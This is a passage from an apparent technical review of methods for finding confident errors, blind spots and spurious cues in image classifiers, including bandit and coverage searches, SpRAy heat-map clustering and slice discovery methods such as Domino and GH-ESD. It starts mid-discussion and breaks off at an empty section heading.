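To check the first stage, the team measured how evenly the errors were spread over the partitions, using the entropy $-\sum_p s_p \log_2 s_p$, where $s_p$ is the share of all errors that lie in partition $p$. The entropy is 3 when eight partitions contain equal shares and 0 when one partition contains every error. Across the four datasets, it was 32–37% lower than after randomly reassigning the same items to partitions of the same sizes. From a starting entropy of 3, this is like going from eight equal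 shares to about four. The partitions also concentrated errors more than those produced by k-means, a standard clustering method, whether k-means used features, confidence scores or both.

The team compared search strategies by cumulative regret, the gap between a strategy's total utility and that of an ideal strategy that always queries the partition with the highest expected utility. On the photographs, the new algorithm had lower regret than every other bandit method the team tried. On Amazon reviews, an existing method with a fixed discount of 0.5 did slightly better. The complete procedure also had lower regret on the photographs than querying random images, the least confident predictions or the images least similar to the training set. Finding the least similar images requires the training images, which the complete procedure doesn't use. The team plotted regret but didn't report the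 numbers, so it isn't clear how many labels the procedure saves.

Three partitions of the photographs mostly contained white chihuahuas, white cats and brown dogs, respectively. The algorithm queried the white cats less often, because the classifier had trained on such cats and got most of them right. It queried the chihuahuas often until it ran out of them. A developer can see more clearly from these partitions than from a list of separate errors that the classifier mistakes light-coloured dogs for cats.

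None of the classifiers was a convolutional network. The main results are for decision trees, which classify by a series of yes/no tests. The appendix adds other models, including logistic regression on the photographs and a fully connected neural network with five hidden layers on the Amazon reviews. The classifiers received each photograph as a list of ones and zeros marking which super-pixels (small patches of similar neighbouring pixels) it contained. The planted bias suited the method because fur colour is visible in such patches. The experiment doesn't show that the search would work as well for a cue that super-pixels describe poorly.

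Lakkaraju and colleagues search only the confident predictions of one class, use the results so far to choose each new query, and treat the classifier as a black box. In their survey of convolutional networks, Zhang and Zhu attribute to them a different procedure, none of which they use. It groups all points in a convolutional network's feature space into thousands of pseudo-categories, shows random samples from each and looks for groups that mix different kinds of object. In separate work, other researchers have since searched for blind spots by clustering learned embeddings.

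### Rewarding variety

Under the utility of Lakkaraju and colleagues, the fiftieth white chihuahua is worth as much as the first brown dog. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, saw two further problems. The utility doesn't reward errors for marking out the extent of a blind spot, and it values a freak case as highly as an error in a region full of images. They proposed to measure how well the errors found so far cover the whole set of images $X$ under search:

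$$U(Q) = \sum_{x \in X} c_x \max_{q \in S}\, e^{-d(x,q)/\sigma}$$

$Q$ is the set of queried images, $S$ is the set of errors among them, $c_x$ is the classifier's confidence on image $x$, and $d$ is the distance between two images. The constant $\sigma$ sets how far an error's coverage extends. Each image counts according to its similarity to the nearest known error.

Suppose there are two distant clumps of 100 and 50 images, all with a confidence of 0.9, and that any two images in the same clump have a similarity of 0.8. The first error found in the larger clump adds about $100 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 = 72$. A second error there adds almost nothing, while the first error found in the smaller clump adds about 36.

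To choose a query, the search multiplies each image's estimated probability of being an error by the coverage it would add. The estimates start from the classifier's confidence, and each new label updates them for the image's whole cluster:

$$\phi = \frac{\lambda\phi_0 + \text{errors found in the cluster}}{\lambda + \text{queries in the cluster}}$$

With a starting estimate $\phi_0$ of 0.1 and $\lambda = 5$, three errors in five queries raise the estimate to 0.35.

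Bansal and Weld repeated the cat-and-dog test with a network of two convolutional and three fully connected layers. They removed black cats from the training set and searched the images that the network classified as dogs. The search measured distances between raw pixels, without access to the network's activations. In the table, the upper bound is the coverage that the same greedy search would reach if it were given every error in advance.

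| Dataset | Average gain in coverage over the bandit | Share of the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective sentences | 24% | 63% |
| Film reviews | 43% | 59% |
| Amazon reviews | 42% | 74% |
| Cats and dogs | 46% | 48% |

The gains over the bandit are expected, because it wasn't designed to maximise coverage. Simply querying the least confident predictions also gave better coverage than the bandit. Coverage reached the smallest share of its upper bound on the photographs, perhaps because pixel distance is a poor measure of which animals look alike.

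The first errors that an ideal bandit policy found were mostly striped cats near a cage, while the coverage search found a more varied set. Bansal and Weld had removed black cats, not striped ones, so the network may also have had an unplanned blind spot, though five photographs are too few to establish that.

### Errors that the confidence already predicts

In *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, Maurer and Bennette (2018) argued that many of these confident errors are not discoveries at all. If a classifier's confidence is accurate, it should be wrong on 35% of predictions at a confidence of 0.65 and on 1% at 0.99. A search that finds errors at these rates has only confirmed that the confidence can be trusted. They proposed the standardized discovery ratio, which divides the number of errors found by the number to expect:

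$$\text{SDR} = \frac{|S|}{\sum_{q \in Q}(1-c_q)}$$

If a search finds 30 errors in 100 queries at a confidence of 0.7, the ratio of observed to expected errors is 1. If it finds 15 errors in 100 queries at a confidence of 0.95, the ratio is 3, so the second search reveals more about where the classifier is overconfident, even though it finds fewer errors.

Maurer and Bennette also tested the coverage search on 1,000 random samples of 1,000 items from each of the same four datasets, with 100 queries per sample. Querying the least confident predictions consistently gave better coverage than the coverage search did, the opposite of what Bansal and Weld had found. Maurer and Bennette traced the problem to the search's utility, which multiplies by the confidence of the images near an error but ignores the confidence of the error itself. Many easy, low-confidence errors can therefore score well.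 *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) repeats this criticism.

The paper's own utility function gives each error a reward of $\log(1/(1-c))$, where $c$ is the model's confidence. The reward is 1.05 at a confidence of 0.65 and 4.61 at 0.99. To encourage variety, the function subtracts the average distance from each image to the nearest error found. A logistic regression, refitted after each label, estimates which images are likely to be errors.

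On the cat and dog images, with a network of eight convolutional layers, this search's median discovery ratio was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of both the bandit and the search for the least confident predictions. On two text datasets, where the classifiers were most overconfident just above the threshold, all four strategies did about equally well. The best strategy depends on where a classifier is overconfident, which a developer usually doesn't know beforehand.

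A high discovery ratio doesn't prove a network has a blind spot. If the network is right on only 80% of the images it classifies with 0.95 confidence, even a random sample of those images will have a ratio of about 4. Lowering the network's confidence scores would bring the ratio down to 1 without changing its answers or the cues it uses. The ratio is evidence of a blind spot when it is much higher for one kind of image than for others at the same confidence.

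*Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (2021) keeps the discovery ratio as its objective and guides the search by adversarial distance, which is how far an input must move before the prediction changes.

### Combining people and algorithms

*Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) returns to asking people to invent their own examples, but gives them hints. The hints are simple rules, learned to approximate how the classifier makes its confident predictions. For the cat-and-dog classifier, one rule might be "a black animal is a dog". A bandit algorithm chooses the most promising rules to show, and a worker sees one rule and tries to produce an example that breaks it. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* reports a user study on three datasets in which this approach found unknown unknowns more efficiently than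 earlier methods.

People can easily write a sentence that breaks a rule, but producing a photograph is harder. In 2021, Han, Dong and Demartini, in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, therefore used people's descriptions of existing photographs:

1. Train a classifier on ResNet-50 features of 1,000 photographs of birds, zebras and trains. The test photographs also include aeroplanes, giraffes and clocks, which the classifier has no way to name.
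2. Take five people's captions for each test photograph and turn the nouns into a second set of features.
3. For each confident prediction, rank the other photographs by similarity, once with the network's features and once with those from the captions.
4. Select the 100 photographs for which the two rankings agree least, add them to the training set with labels from the captions, and train again.

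At the start, the classifier's average confidence was 0.785 when it misclassified photographs of the three missing classes and 0.678 when it misclassified photographs of the classes it was trained on. Accuracy rose from 0.46 in the first round to 0.83 in the fifth when the team added only photographs of the missing classes, and reached 0.82 in the tenth round when it added photographs of any class. The version that added photographs of any class found more unknown unknowns than the bandit or the coverage search. But with up to 500 added photographs, those from the coverage search improved the classifier more, because they were spread more evenly over the missing classes.

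These comparisons count only the selected photographs as labelling effort, but the method also needs five captions for each of the roughly 1,000 test photographs before it can select any. The team took its labels from these captions, so it could have found most of the errors without a search by comparing the captions with the predictions. The method makes most sense when captions already exist, as they did in this experiment.

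### How many labels are enough

A query budget limits how many labels a search can use but doesn't show whether serious errors remain. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) proposed a rule for when to stop. They use "unknown unknown" differently, to mean a kind of failure that has not yet appeared in testing, whatever the system's confidence.

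The rule builds on the Good–Turing estimator of 1953, which estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If a model makes eight kinds of error on 500 random images, and three of them occur only once, the estimate is 3/500, or 0.6%.

A tester who recalculates this estimate after every image and stops as soon as it looks low enough will too often stop after a lucky run. Li and colleagues compute an upper bound that holds simultaneously across all steps with a chosen probability, so the tester can check it at any time. Someone still has to decide when two errors are of the same kind. The basic method also needs random samples of the inputs the system will receive in use, which a targeted search such as the bandit doesn't provide. An extension allows targeted selection if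 the tester knows how it differs from random sampling. Li and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and on records of AI coding agents, not on image classifiers.

Even a simple check with a sample size fixed in advance can require many labels. To conclude with 95% confidence that new kinds of error occur on fewer than 1% of images, a tester must label 299 random images and find no new kind of error.

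## Finding cues that a network should not rely on

A search for confident errors reveals a bad cue only if the cue fails on some of the available images, and a biased dataset may contain few or none of these. Two other methods examine how a network reaches its answers, including the correct ones. Zhang and colleagues, who trained the lipstick network, compare the evidence behind different outputs of one network. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) groups images by the regions that contributed to the prediction.

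### Comparing the evidence for different attributes

Zhang's method is for networks that predict several attributes of each image. A smile is visible around the mouth and black hair on top of the head, so a network that has learned both properly should use different parts of the picture for them. If most of the smiling people in the training set also have a certain kind of eyes, and so do most of the black-haired ones, the network may use the eyes for both. The method looks for such overlaps in four steps:

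1. For one training image, write the score of attribute $i$ as a weighted sum of the activations $x$ in a convolutional layer, $Y_i \approx v_i^\top x + \beta_i$. Back-propagation supplies the weights.
2. Across all training images, select a small set of activations that reproduces the attribute's scores well, and set the other weights in $v_i$ to zero.
3. For each pair of attributes, compute the cosine similarity between $v_i$ and $v_j$.
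4. Repeat this for every training image that has at least one of the two attributes, and collect the results into a distribution $Q$.

Suppose a layer has one unit each for the eyes, the mouth and the hair. If the weights are (3, 4, 0) for smiling and (3, 0, 4) for black hair, the similarity is $9/(5 \times 5) = 0.36$. Without the shared weight on the eyes, it would be 0. The team used the first convolutional layer, where positions are most precise. Units in that layer mostly respond to edges, so the similarity mainly measures whether two attributes depend on the same places in the image.

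People then mark how the attributes ought to be related. For CelebA, the team marked 597 of the 780 possible pairs, 549 of them as unrelated. The team also trained a network on 24 attributes from SUN, a collection of about 14,000 photographs of scenes, and marked 146 of the 276 pairs as positively or negatively related. Marking pairs takes much less work than labelling a new dataset, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of attributes.

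Each kind of mark gets an expected distribution $P$, a bell curve with the mean and variance of the similarities over all pairs with that mark. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly the network's distribution fits it:

$$KL(P\,\|\,Q) = \int_{-1}^{1} P(c)\,\log\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}\,dc$$

The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are the same, and large if the network rarely has the similarities that people expect. For example, if the similarities are grouped into negative, near zero and positive, with expected shares of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 and network shares of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the divergence is $0.8\log 4 - 0.1\log 7 = 0.91$. An attribute's score is the average divergence over all the marked pairs that include it, so one mistaken mark has little effect.

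A weakness of the method is that its expected values come from the network under test, so it assumes that the network has learned most pairs well. If the network used the eyes for nearly everything, large overlaps would be normal and few pairs would stand out.

### Lipstick, earrings and foliage

Double chin and lipstick were among the four attributes with the highest divergence, although the network's error rate on double chin was only 4.5%, well below its average. For lipstick, heat maps showed the network using parts of the face unrelated to lipstick, which is consistent with the earlier test on edited mouths.

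Whether an overlap counts as a fault depends on how people mark the pair. The method will flag a network that uses moustaches to recognise neckties if people mark the two as unrelated, but not if they mark them as positively related. Zhang and colleagues suggest leaving doubtful pairs unmarked.

They divide the conflicts into failure modes and blind spots. A failure mode is a link between two attributes that the network shouldn't have made, or that it made in the wrong direction. They use "blind spot" in an unusual sense, to mean a missing link between two attributes that people consider related. The face network had five blind spots. It had not linked "attractive" with earrings, necklaces or neckties, and it had not learned that a chubby face is rarely oval or that a hat tends to hide a fringe. On the scene photographs, the largest divergence was for a missing negative link between foliage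 and "man-made".

Some of these missing links seem desirable. A network that predicts attractiveness without using earrings as a cue is arguably better than one that uses them, and many real places contain both leaves and buildings. Zhang and colleagues attribute the second missing link to training images that show vegetation and man-made things together, and recommend collecting more images with only one of the two. They didn't test whether any of the missing links lowered accuracy.

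If the network wrongly links smiling with black hair, it should do badly on people who have only one of the two, and the method picks whichever of these combinations is rarer in the training set. To test these failure modes, the team compared accuracy on such combinations with accuracy on all test images that share one of the two labels. The baseline picked combinations from the label counts, without examining the network. Drops in accuracy are given in percentage points.

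| Failure modes tested | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, failure modes | Drop | Drop for the baseline's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, top 5 | 73.81% | 40.22% | 33.59 | 13.73 |
| CelebA, top 25 | 67.06% | 49.23% | 17.83 | 8.45 |
| SUN, top 40 | 68.65% | 38.98% | 29.68 | 27.47 |
| SUN, top 50 | 65.73% | 38.86% | 26.87 | 23.67 |

In the five worst combinations on CelebA, the network was wrong more often than right, as one would expect if a cue pointed to the wrong answer. The method beat the baseline by a lot on faces and by a little on scenes, but the baseline may have been weak. According to the paper, it chose the pairs whose labels had the highest entropy. Entropy is highest when the combinations are equally common, so, taken literally, the baseline searched for bias among the most balanced pairs. The test images also contained enough of the rare combinations to measure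 accuracy on them, so counting errors for each combination would have found the same failures. The method is more useful when no such test images exist.

Examining the network provides information that label counts alone do not. The team trained 70 networks on deliberately biased datasets, removing between a quarter and all of the images on which two chosen labels disagreed. The divergence usually fell as the bias decreased, but by very different amounts for different pairs of labels. A slight bias between heavy makeup and pointy noses distorted the network a great deal, while a slight bias between "male" and oval faces had little effect.

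The method cannot flag a cue that isn't one of the network's attributes. For example, if the photographs of smiling people carried a watermark, the method would not mark any pair of attributes as conflicting with it.

### Grouping heat maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues found a watermark in PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures carry a source tag, a line of text near the bottom edge, which researchers had not noticed in years of using the dataset. They compare classifiers that use such cues to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the reactions of the people around it.

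Their heat maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a class score among the pixels. It starts at the output and works backwards. If $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$ in the next layer, unit $i$ receives the relevance

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, it passes 4 to the first input and 2 to the second. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevances of all the pixels add up to the class score.

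Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) groups similar heat maps so that a person does not have to study thousands of them one by one. It shrinks the heat maps for a class to a grid of 20 by 20 and links each one to its nearest neighbours. Let $W$ be the matrix with a 1 for every linked pair, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix with each map's number of links. The matrix $L = D - W$ has one eigenvalue of zero for each group of maps that has no links to the rest. Four heat maps linked in two separate pairs give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2. Adding one link between the pairs changes them to 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41, and the second eigenvalue is still much smaller than the third. A few small eigenvalues followed by a jump therefore indicate distinct groups. A person then examines these groups, which may correspond to different ways of recognising the class. The team used a rescaled version of $L$ to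 compare classes of different sizes.

For the horse classifier, the analysis produced four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding equipment, tags on upright pictures, and tags on wide pictures. When the team removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the classifier changed its answer to "horse".

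This well-known example is weaker evidence for SpRAy on convolutional networks than it seems. The classifier was an older design that summarises hand-crafted image measurements (Fisher vectors), and the team had already found the tag by inspecting heat maps by eye. Removing the tag hardly changed the output of a convolutional network fine-tuned on PASCAL VOC images. Accuracy scores would not have revealed this difference, because the two classifiers had similar average precision on horses (80.45% and 81.60%).

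A less famous result is better evidence. Using SpRAy, the team found a small group of aeroplane pictures for which the convolutional network relied on the top and bottom edges. The network needs square inputs, so the team had extended wide photographs by repeating their border pixels, which for aeroplanes often produced strips of plain blue. They had not noticed the network's reliance on these strips when they looked through heat maps for all 20 classes. Replacing the strips with random noise lowered the aeroplane score considerably, and using sky-blue strips on pictures without aeroplanes raised it. The network still recognised most aeroplanes mainly by their bodies, so the strips were an additional cue.

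SpRAy compares only where the relevance lies in each picture. The horse tag formed two groups because it appears in different places on upright and wide pictures. A tag placed at random might form no group. A cue present in every picture of a class would not create a separate group either.

### Looking for a cue that nobody suspects

Explanations have often confirmed suspicions that a network relies on a particular cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether they also help someone who doesn't know what to look for. The team added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class of each training set as a cue. The images were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. The team classed a network as faulty if adding the cue to images of other classes switched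 its answer to the cue's class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

Four kinds of heat map marked the tag when the tester chose an image that had one. The team scored how closely each heat map matched an ideal one that marks only the tag. A score of 0.5 to 0.7 is a moderate match, and anything above 0.75 is a close one. For hand X-rays, the faulty network's heat maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81, but the normal network's scored between 0.46 and 0.61 on the same images, even though that network ignored the tag. On the dog photographs, the simplest kind of heat map scored 0.71 for the faulty network and 0.76 for the normal one. A bright spot on a tag is therefore poor evidence that the network relies on it. To check, a tester has to add or remove the tag, as Lapuschkin's team did. None of the heat maps reliably revealed the blur, even to a tester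 who knew about it.

A tester who doesn't suspect a tag may only examine images without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared the normal and faulty networks' heat maps on such images and concluded that they give no clear warning. The maps did look different on the hand X-rays, however, where three of the four kinds of heat map had similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39. In practice, a tester has no normal network for comparison, and a heat map of an untagged image cannot point to a tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed another measure for the same situation and argued that some explanations may be effective.

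The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Only some of them knew that the classifier might rely on a spurious cue. The table gives their median ratings from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Concept scores measure how strongly a class depends on a property the tester chooses, such as stripes.

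| Explanation shown | Normal network, not warned | Normal network, warned | Faulty network, not warned | Faulty network, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People rejected the faulty network only if they had been warned and saw concept scores. Without a warning, heat maps and concept scores lowered its rating from 4 to 3, which indicates some doubt but not rejection. Influential training images didn't help people tell the two networks apart.

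The main experiments didn't cover SpRAy or Zhang's method, but the results are relevant to both. SpRAy avoids one of the problems because it goes through every image of a class, including those with the cue, whether or not anyone suspects it. The aeroplane strips show that this can work. But misleading heat maps can still affect SpRAy, it can miss cues such as blur that heat maps don't show, and someone has to recognise that a group is suspicious. With Zhang's method, people can mark hundreds of pairs as unrelated in advance, so nobody has to guess which pair has gone wrong. But Adebayo's team found that scores for ordinary medical concepts didn't reveal a hospital tag unless the tester included the tag as a concept. A comparison limited to the network's own attributes would probably miss the tag too.

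The search is still needed for newer networks because, according to *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), neither larger models nor training without labels removes the reliance on spurious cues. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) maps the concepts inside a vision transformer and the connections between them, then looks for concepts that the model uses for a class but that would rarely occur with it in unbiased data. It reports finding such cues for the ImageNet classes "freight car" and "hummingbird" without human annotation. This definition of a spurious cue still depends on a standard for what unbiased data would look like. In Zhang's method, that standard comes from the marked pairs.

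SpRAy is still used, mainly to sort training images by whether they contain a cue so that other methods can correct the network. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested it on small datasets in which very few images broke the link between cue and class. It performed poorly with complex features and with such severe imbalance, but they knew of no broadly suitable alternative except labelling the images by hand.

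## Grouping a network's errors to find its blind spots

SpRAy sorts heat maps without checking which predictions are wrong, whereas slice discovery methods start from the errors. They search labelled images that the network didn't train on for groups that share a property and a high error rate. For example, networks for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays have learned to look for the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022, *Domino*). These networks often make mistakes on patients without a drain, for whom a missed collapsed lung could be fatal. A developer can't directly compute the error rate for that group if nobody has recorded which X-rays show a drain.

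Most methods follow a similar procedure:

1. Turn each labelled image into an embedding, using the network under test or another one.
2. Divide the images into groups so that the errors concentrate in some of them.
3. Describe what the images in each group have in common.
4. Collect new images that fit the description and measure the network's accuracy on them.

The fourth step is necessary because a method that searches for errors will always return some. Suppose that a network correctly classifies 90% of photographs that show zebras with people. A method that returns only the misclassified 10% gives the impression that the network always fails on such pictures, as Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*.

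### Domino

For ordinary photographs, Domino uses embeddings from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images paired with text. CLIP embeds images and text in the same space, so a photograph of a dog lies close to the words "a photo of a dog".

Domino then fits a mixture model, which assumes that every image belongs to one of 25 hidden groups. Each group $S_j$ has its own bell-shaped distribution of embeddings $z$, its own mix of true labels $y$ and its own mix of predictions $\hat y$. The fit maximises

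$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

Because the model has separate terms for labels and predictions, it can form a group consisting mainly of false alarms, where most labels are "no bird" and most predictions are "bird". Domino returns the groups where the mix of predictions differs most from the mix of labels.

The constant $\gamma$ sets how much labels and predictions count compared with appearance. Suppose two groups are equally large and an image's embedding fits group A four times as well as group B. In A, half of the images share the image's true label and half share its predicted label. In B, both shares are 90%. With $\gamma = 1$, the products are $4 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1$ for A and $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ for B, so A is the slightly better match. With the team's setting of $\gamma = 10$, the product for B is over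 30,000 times that for A. A high value keeps errors of one type together even when the images look less alike. The team recommends lowering it if the groups make no sense to a person.

To describe a group, Domino averages the embeddings of its images and subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class. This removes what all pictures of the class share. Domino then picks the phrase whose text embedding has the largest dot product with the difference. For ImageNet, the candidates were "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia.

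Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 trained networks, each with a known weak group. They created the weak groups by making one kind of image rare in training, by linking a cue to the label, or by giving one kind of image wrong labels. All but 30 of the networks were image classifiers that used ResNet-18, a convolutional architecture. Domino found 36% of the weak groups, while earlier methods found at most 23%. On natural images, its top-ranked phrase named the group correctly in 35–41% of cases, depending on how the team had created the weakness.

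Some of the misses may not be failures, because a trained network can have blind spots besides the planted one. Still, rare groups were harder to find than the other two kinds with every embedding the team tried, because they have few examples to form a cluster. When the weakness came from a cue linked to the label, the mixture model did worse than a trivial method that sorts images by true and predicted label.

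The choice of embedding also affected precision at 10, the share of the top ten images in a discovered group that belong to the planted one. On natural images, CLIP scored nearly 15 percentage points higher than the tested network's own last-layer activations. The gap was much smaller for linked cues, probably because a network that relies on a cue has to represent it. CLIP is a poor choice for specialised images such as X-rays, so the team trained separate embeddings on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports.

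### Spotlight, PlaneSpot and FACTS

Domino's mixture model builds on Spotlight, which d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021) introduced in *The Spotlight*. Spotlight looks for one region at a time in the network's own last-layer representation. An image with representation $x_i$ receives the weight

$$k_i = \max\big(1-\tau\|x_i-\mu\|^2,\;0\big)$$

The weight is 1 at the centre $\mu$ and falls to zero with distance, faster if $\tau$ is large. Spotlight chooses $\mu$ and $\tau$ to maximise the weighted average loss while keeping the sum of the weights at or above a minimum $S$. Without the minimum, the region would shrink to the single image with the highest loss. For image networks, $S$ was set to 2% of the dataset. After each search, the method lowers the losses of the images it has covered and searches again.

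For a ResNet-18 that predicted the gender label of faces, the first three regions Spotlight found mostly contained side views, young children, and faces in shadow or partly hidden. A plain list of the images with the highest losses mixed many kinds of problems. On ImageNet, again with a ResNet-18, one region held various tools and another held green plants that often hid an animal. Both regions included images from many classes, so a method that divides each class separately couldn't find them. But Spotlight measures error only by the loss, so it doesn't distinguish false alarms from misses. Domino has separate terms for labels and predictions to make this distinction.

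Spotlight can also miss a blind spot because the network's representation lacks the information needed to find it. d'Eon and colleagues expect this on Waterbirds. If a network represents only the background, waterbirds on land lie among landbirds on land, most of which the network classifies correctly, so no region has a high average loss. Including the true labels in the grouping, as Domino does, largely avoids the problem, because the background alone identifies the failures among images labelled "waterbird".

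PlaneSpot, proposed by Plumb and colleagues, compresses the network's representation of the images in one class to two dimensions. It adds the network's confidence in the correct class as a third coordinate and clusters the resulting points with a standard mixture model. The team chose two dimensions because clustering is generally easier in a small space. The compression probably also gives the confidence more weight. When Eyuboglu and colleagues added the loss to a full embedding, clustering often failed to find the errors, probably because the other dimensions outweighed the loss. However, two dimensions may not preserve the property that sets a small group apart.

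PlaneSpot ranks its clusters by error rate times number of errors. A cluster with 20 errors among 40 images scores 10, one with 5 errors among 5 images scores 5, and one with 30 errors among 300 images scores 3. Plumb's team tested PlaneSpot on ResNet-18s with planted blind spots and on networks for real photographs, and found it competitive with earlier methods and often better.

FACTS, a method from 2023, first trains a version of the classifier with strong weight decay, which makes it depend more heavily on the easiest cue. An ordinary network may correctly classify some images that conflict with this cue by other means, but the version trained by FACTS misclassifies them more consistently. FACTS then fits a mixture model to separate out these conflicting images.

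*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists results for convolutional ResNet-50s on NICO++, a set of photographs of six broad categories, such as mammals and waterways, in six contexts, such as grass and dim light. Where category and context were most strongly linked, precision at 10 was 0.62 for FACTS and 0.27 for Domino. This advantage applies to misleading cues, and there is no reason to expect FACTS's extra step to help with a group that is merely rare. A developer must also check that the original network makes the same errors as the exaggerated one.

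### Grouping errors by their training images

Images that look alike can be wrong for different reasons. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings*, therefore group test images by the training images that affect their losses. The influence formula connects a test image and a training image through the inverse Hessian, which can be split evenly between the two:

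$$\mathcal{I}(z,z_{\text{test}}) = -\mu(z_{\text{test}})^\top \mu(z), \qquad \mu(z) = H^{-1/2}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The vector $\mu(z)$ is the image's influence embedding. If two test images have the same embedding, every training image has the same influence on both. Clustering these vectors with k-means produces groups of images whose losses depend on the training set in similar ways. For a network with millions of weights, the vectors must first be reduced to fewer dimensions, so each training image has only approximately the same influence on two test images with the same reduced vector.

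Errors tend to stand out in this space without a separate term for them. In logistic regression, the gradient is proportional to the probability the model assigns to the wrong label, so a mistake made with 99% confidence has an influence embedding 99 times as long as a correct prediction with the same features and confidence.

The method combines slice discovery with tracing predictions to the training data, because the most influential training images for a group may reveal why the network fails on it. This could help with the sheep that a network mistook for cows because they lacked a red square. No embedding of those test images could contain the square, but the errors might still form a group because they trace back to the same marked training images.

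Computing influence embeddings requires the network's weights, and the embeddings are subject to the same errors as influence estimates in large networks. Wang's team tested ResNet-18s on SpotCheck, a benchmark of artificial pictures from Plumb and colleagues. SpotCheck creates blind spots by mislabelling some of the training images, so errors in the same blind spot have a common source in the training data. The method may have more trouble when a network fails on white dogs because its training data contained none, since the errors can't be traced to training images of white dogs.

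### Starting from a description

Bias-to-Text, from 2024, looks for words before it forms any groups. It captions the images that the network gets wrong and extracts common keywords. CLIP then measures the average similarity between each keyword $a$ and the images, and the score is

$$r_a = \text{sim}(a,\text{errors}) - \text{sim}(a,\text{correct predictions})$$

"Bird" scores close to zero for a bird classifier because it fits the errors and the correct predictions about equally well. "Forest" scores higher if the network mostly fails on waterbirds in front of trees. LADDER (2025) searches for properties that are missing from the errors. It gives a language model sentences that fit the correct predictions better than the errors, such as ones that mention chest tubes. The language model generates hypotheses about which missing property is associated with the errors, and LADDER tests them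 on the images.

These methods were designed for whole images, but an object detector can find three bicycles in a picture and miss a fourth behind a pedestrian. GH-ESD examines each object separately:

1. A language model lists conditions that might make the task difficult, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". It derives further conditions from captions of image regions.
2. For each object, a model that processes both images and text answers whether a condition holds. Its raw scores for "yes" and "no" give a matching score between 0 and 1:

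$$c = \frac{e^{s_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{s_{\text{yes}}}+e^{s_{\text{no}}}}$$

3. The program keeps a condition only if errors become more common as the matching score rises.

The third step is meant to reject descriptions that fit the images but not the errors. For instance, the program rejected "very distant cars" because errors didn't rise consistently with the matching score. It had too few examples to decide about cars hidden by trees, so this approach also has difficulty with rare groups.

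The test is less strict than it sounds because one favourable window is enough to pass it. The program sorts the objects by matching score, fits a line to the errors within a sliding window, and keeps the condition if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. If a window contains five objects with scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, and only the last is an error, the slope is 20, a hundred times the threshold. The team discards windows with fewer than about five objects, but larger windows would give less erratic slopes. It also tried a rank correlation with a significance test, which worked about equally well and is the safer choice.

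To evaluate GH-ESD, the team had people annotate 21 kinds of detection error from four detectors. YOLO, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet are convolutional, while DETR adds a transformer to a convolutional network. GH-ESD's precision at 10 was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best competing method, which searches combinations of tags. On 21 kinds of error that the convolutional Mask R-CNN made in outlining objects, GH-ESD averaged 0.81 but scored zero for surfboards on land. All these figures may be optimistic, because the team replaced every prediction outside the chosen groups with the correct answer, which removed other errors that could confuse the search on a real detector.

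On image classification, GH-ESD reached 0.69 in the hardest NICO++ setting, compared with 0.62 for FACTS and 0.54 for LADDER. On Waterbirds, Domino, FACTS and GH-ESD all reached a precision of 1.00, so that dataset no longer separates the best methods.

The team also used one of its findings to retrain Faster R-CNN, giving more weight to images with bicycles partly hidden by a person. The detector's average precision on bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary fine-tuning on pictures of bicycles. But the weighted run used a learning rate five times as high, which may account for part of the difference.

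### Adding what the image doesn't contain

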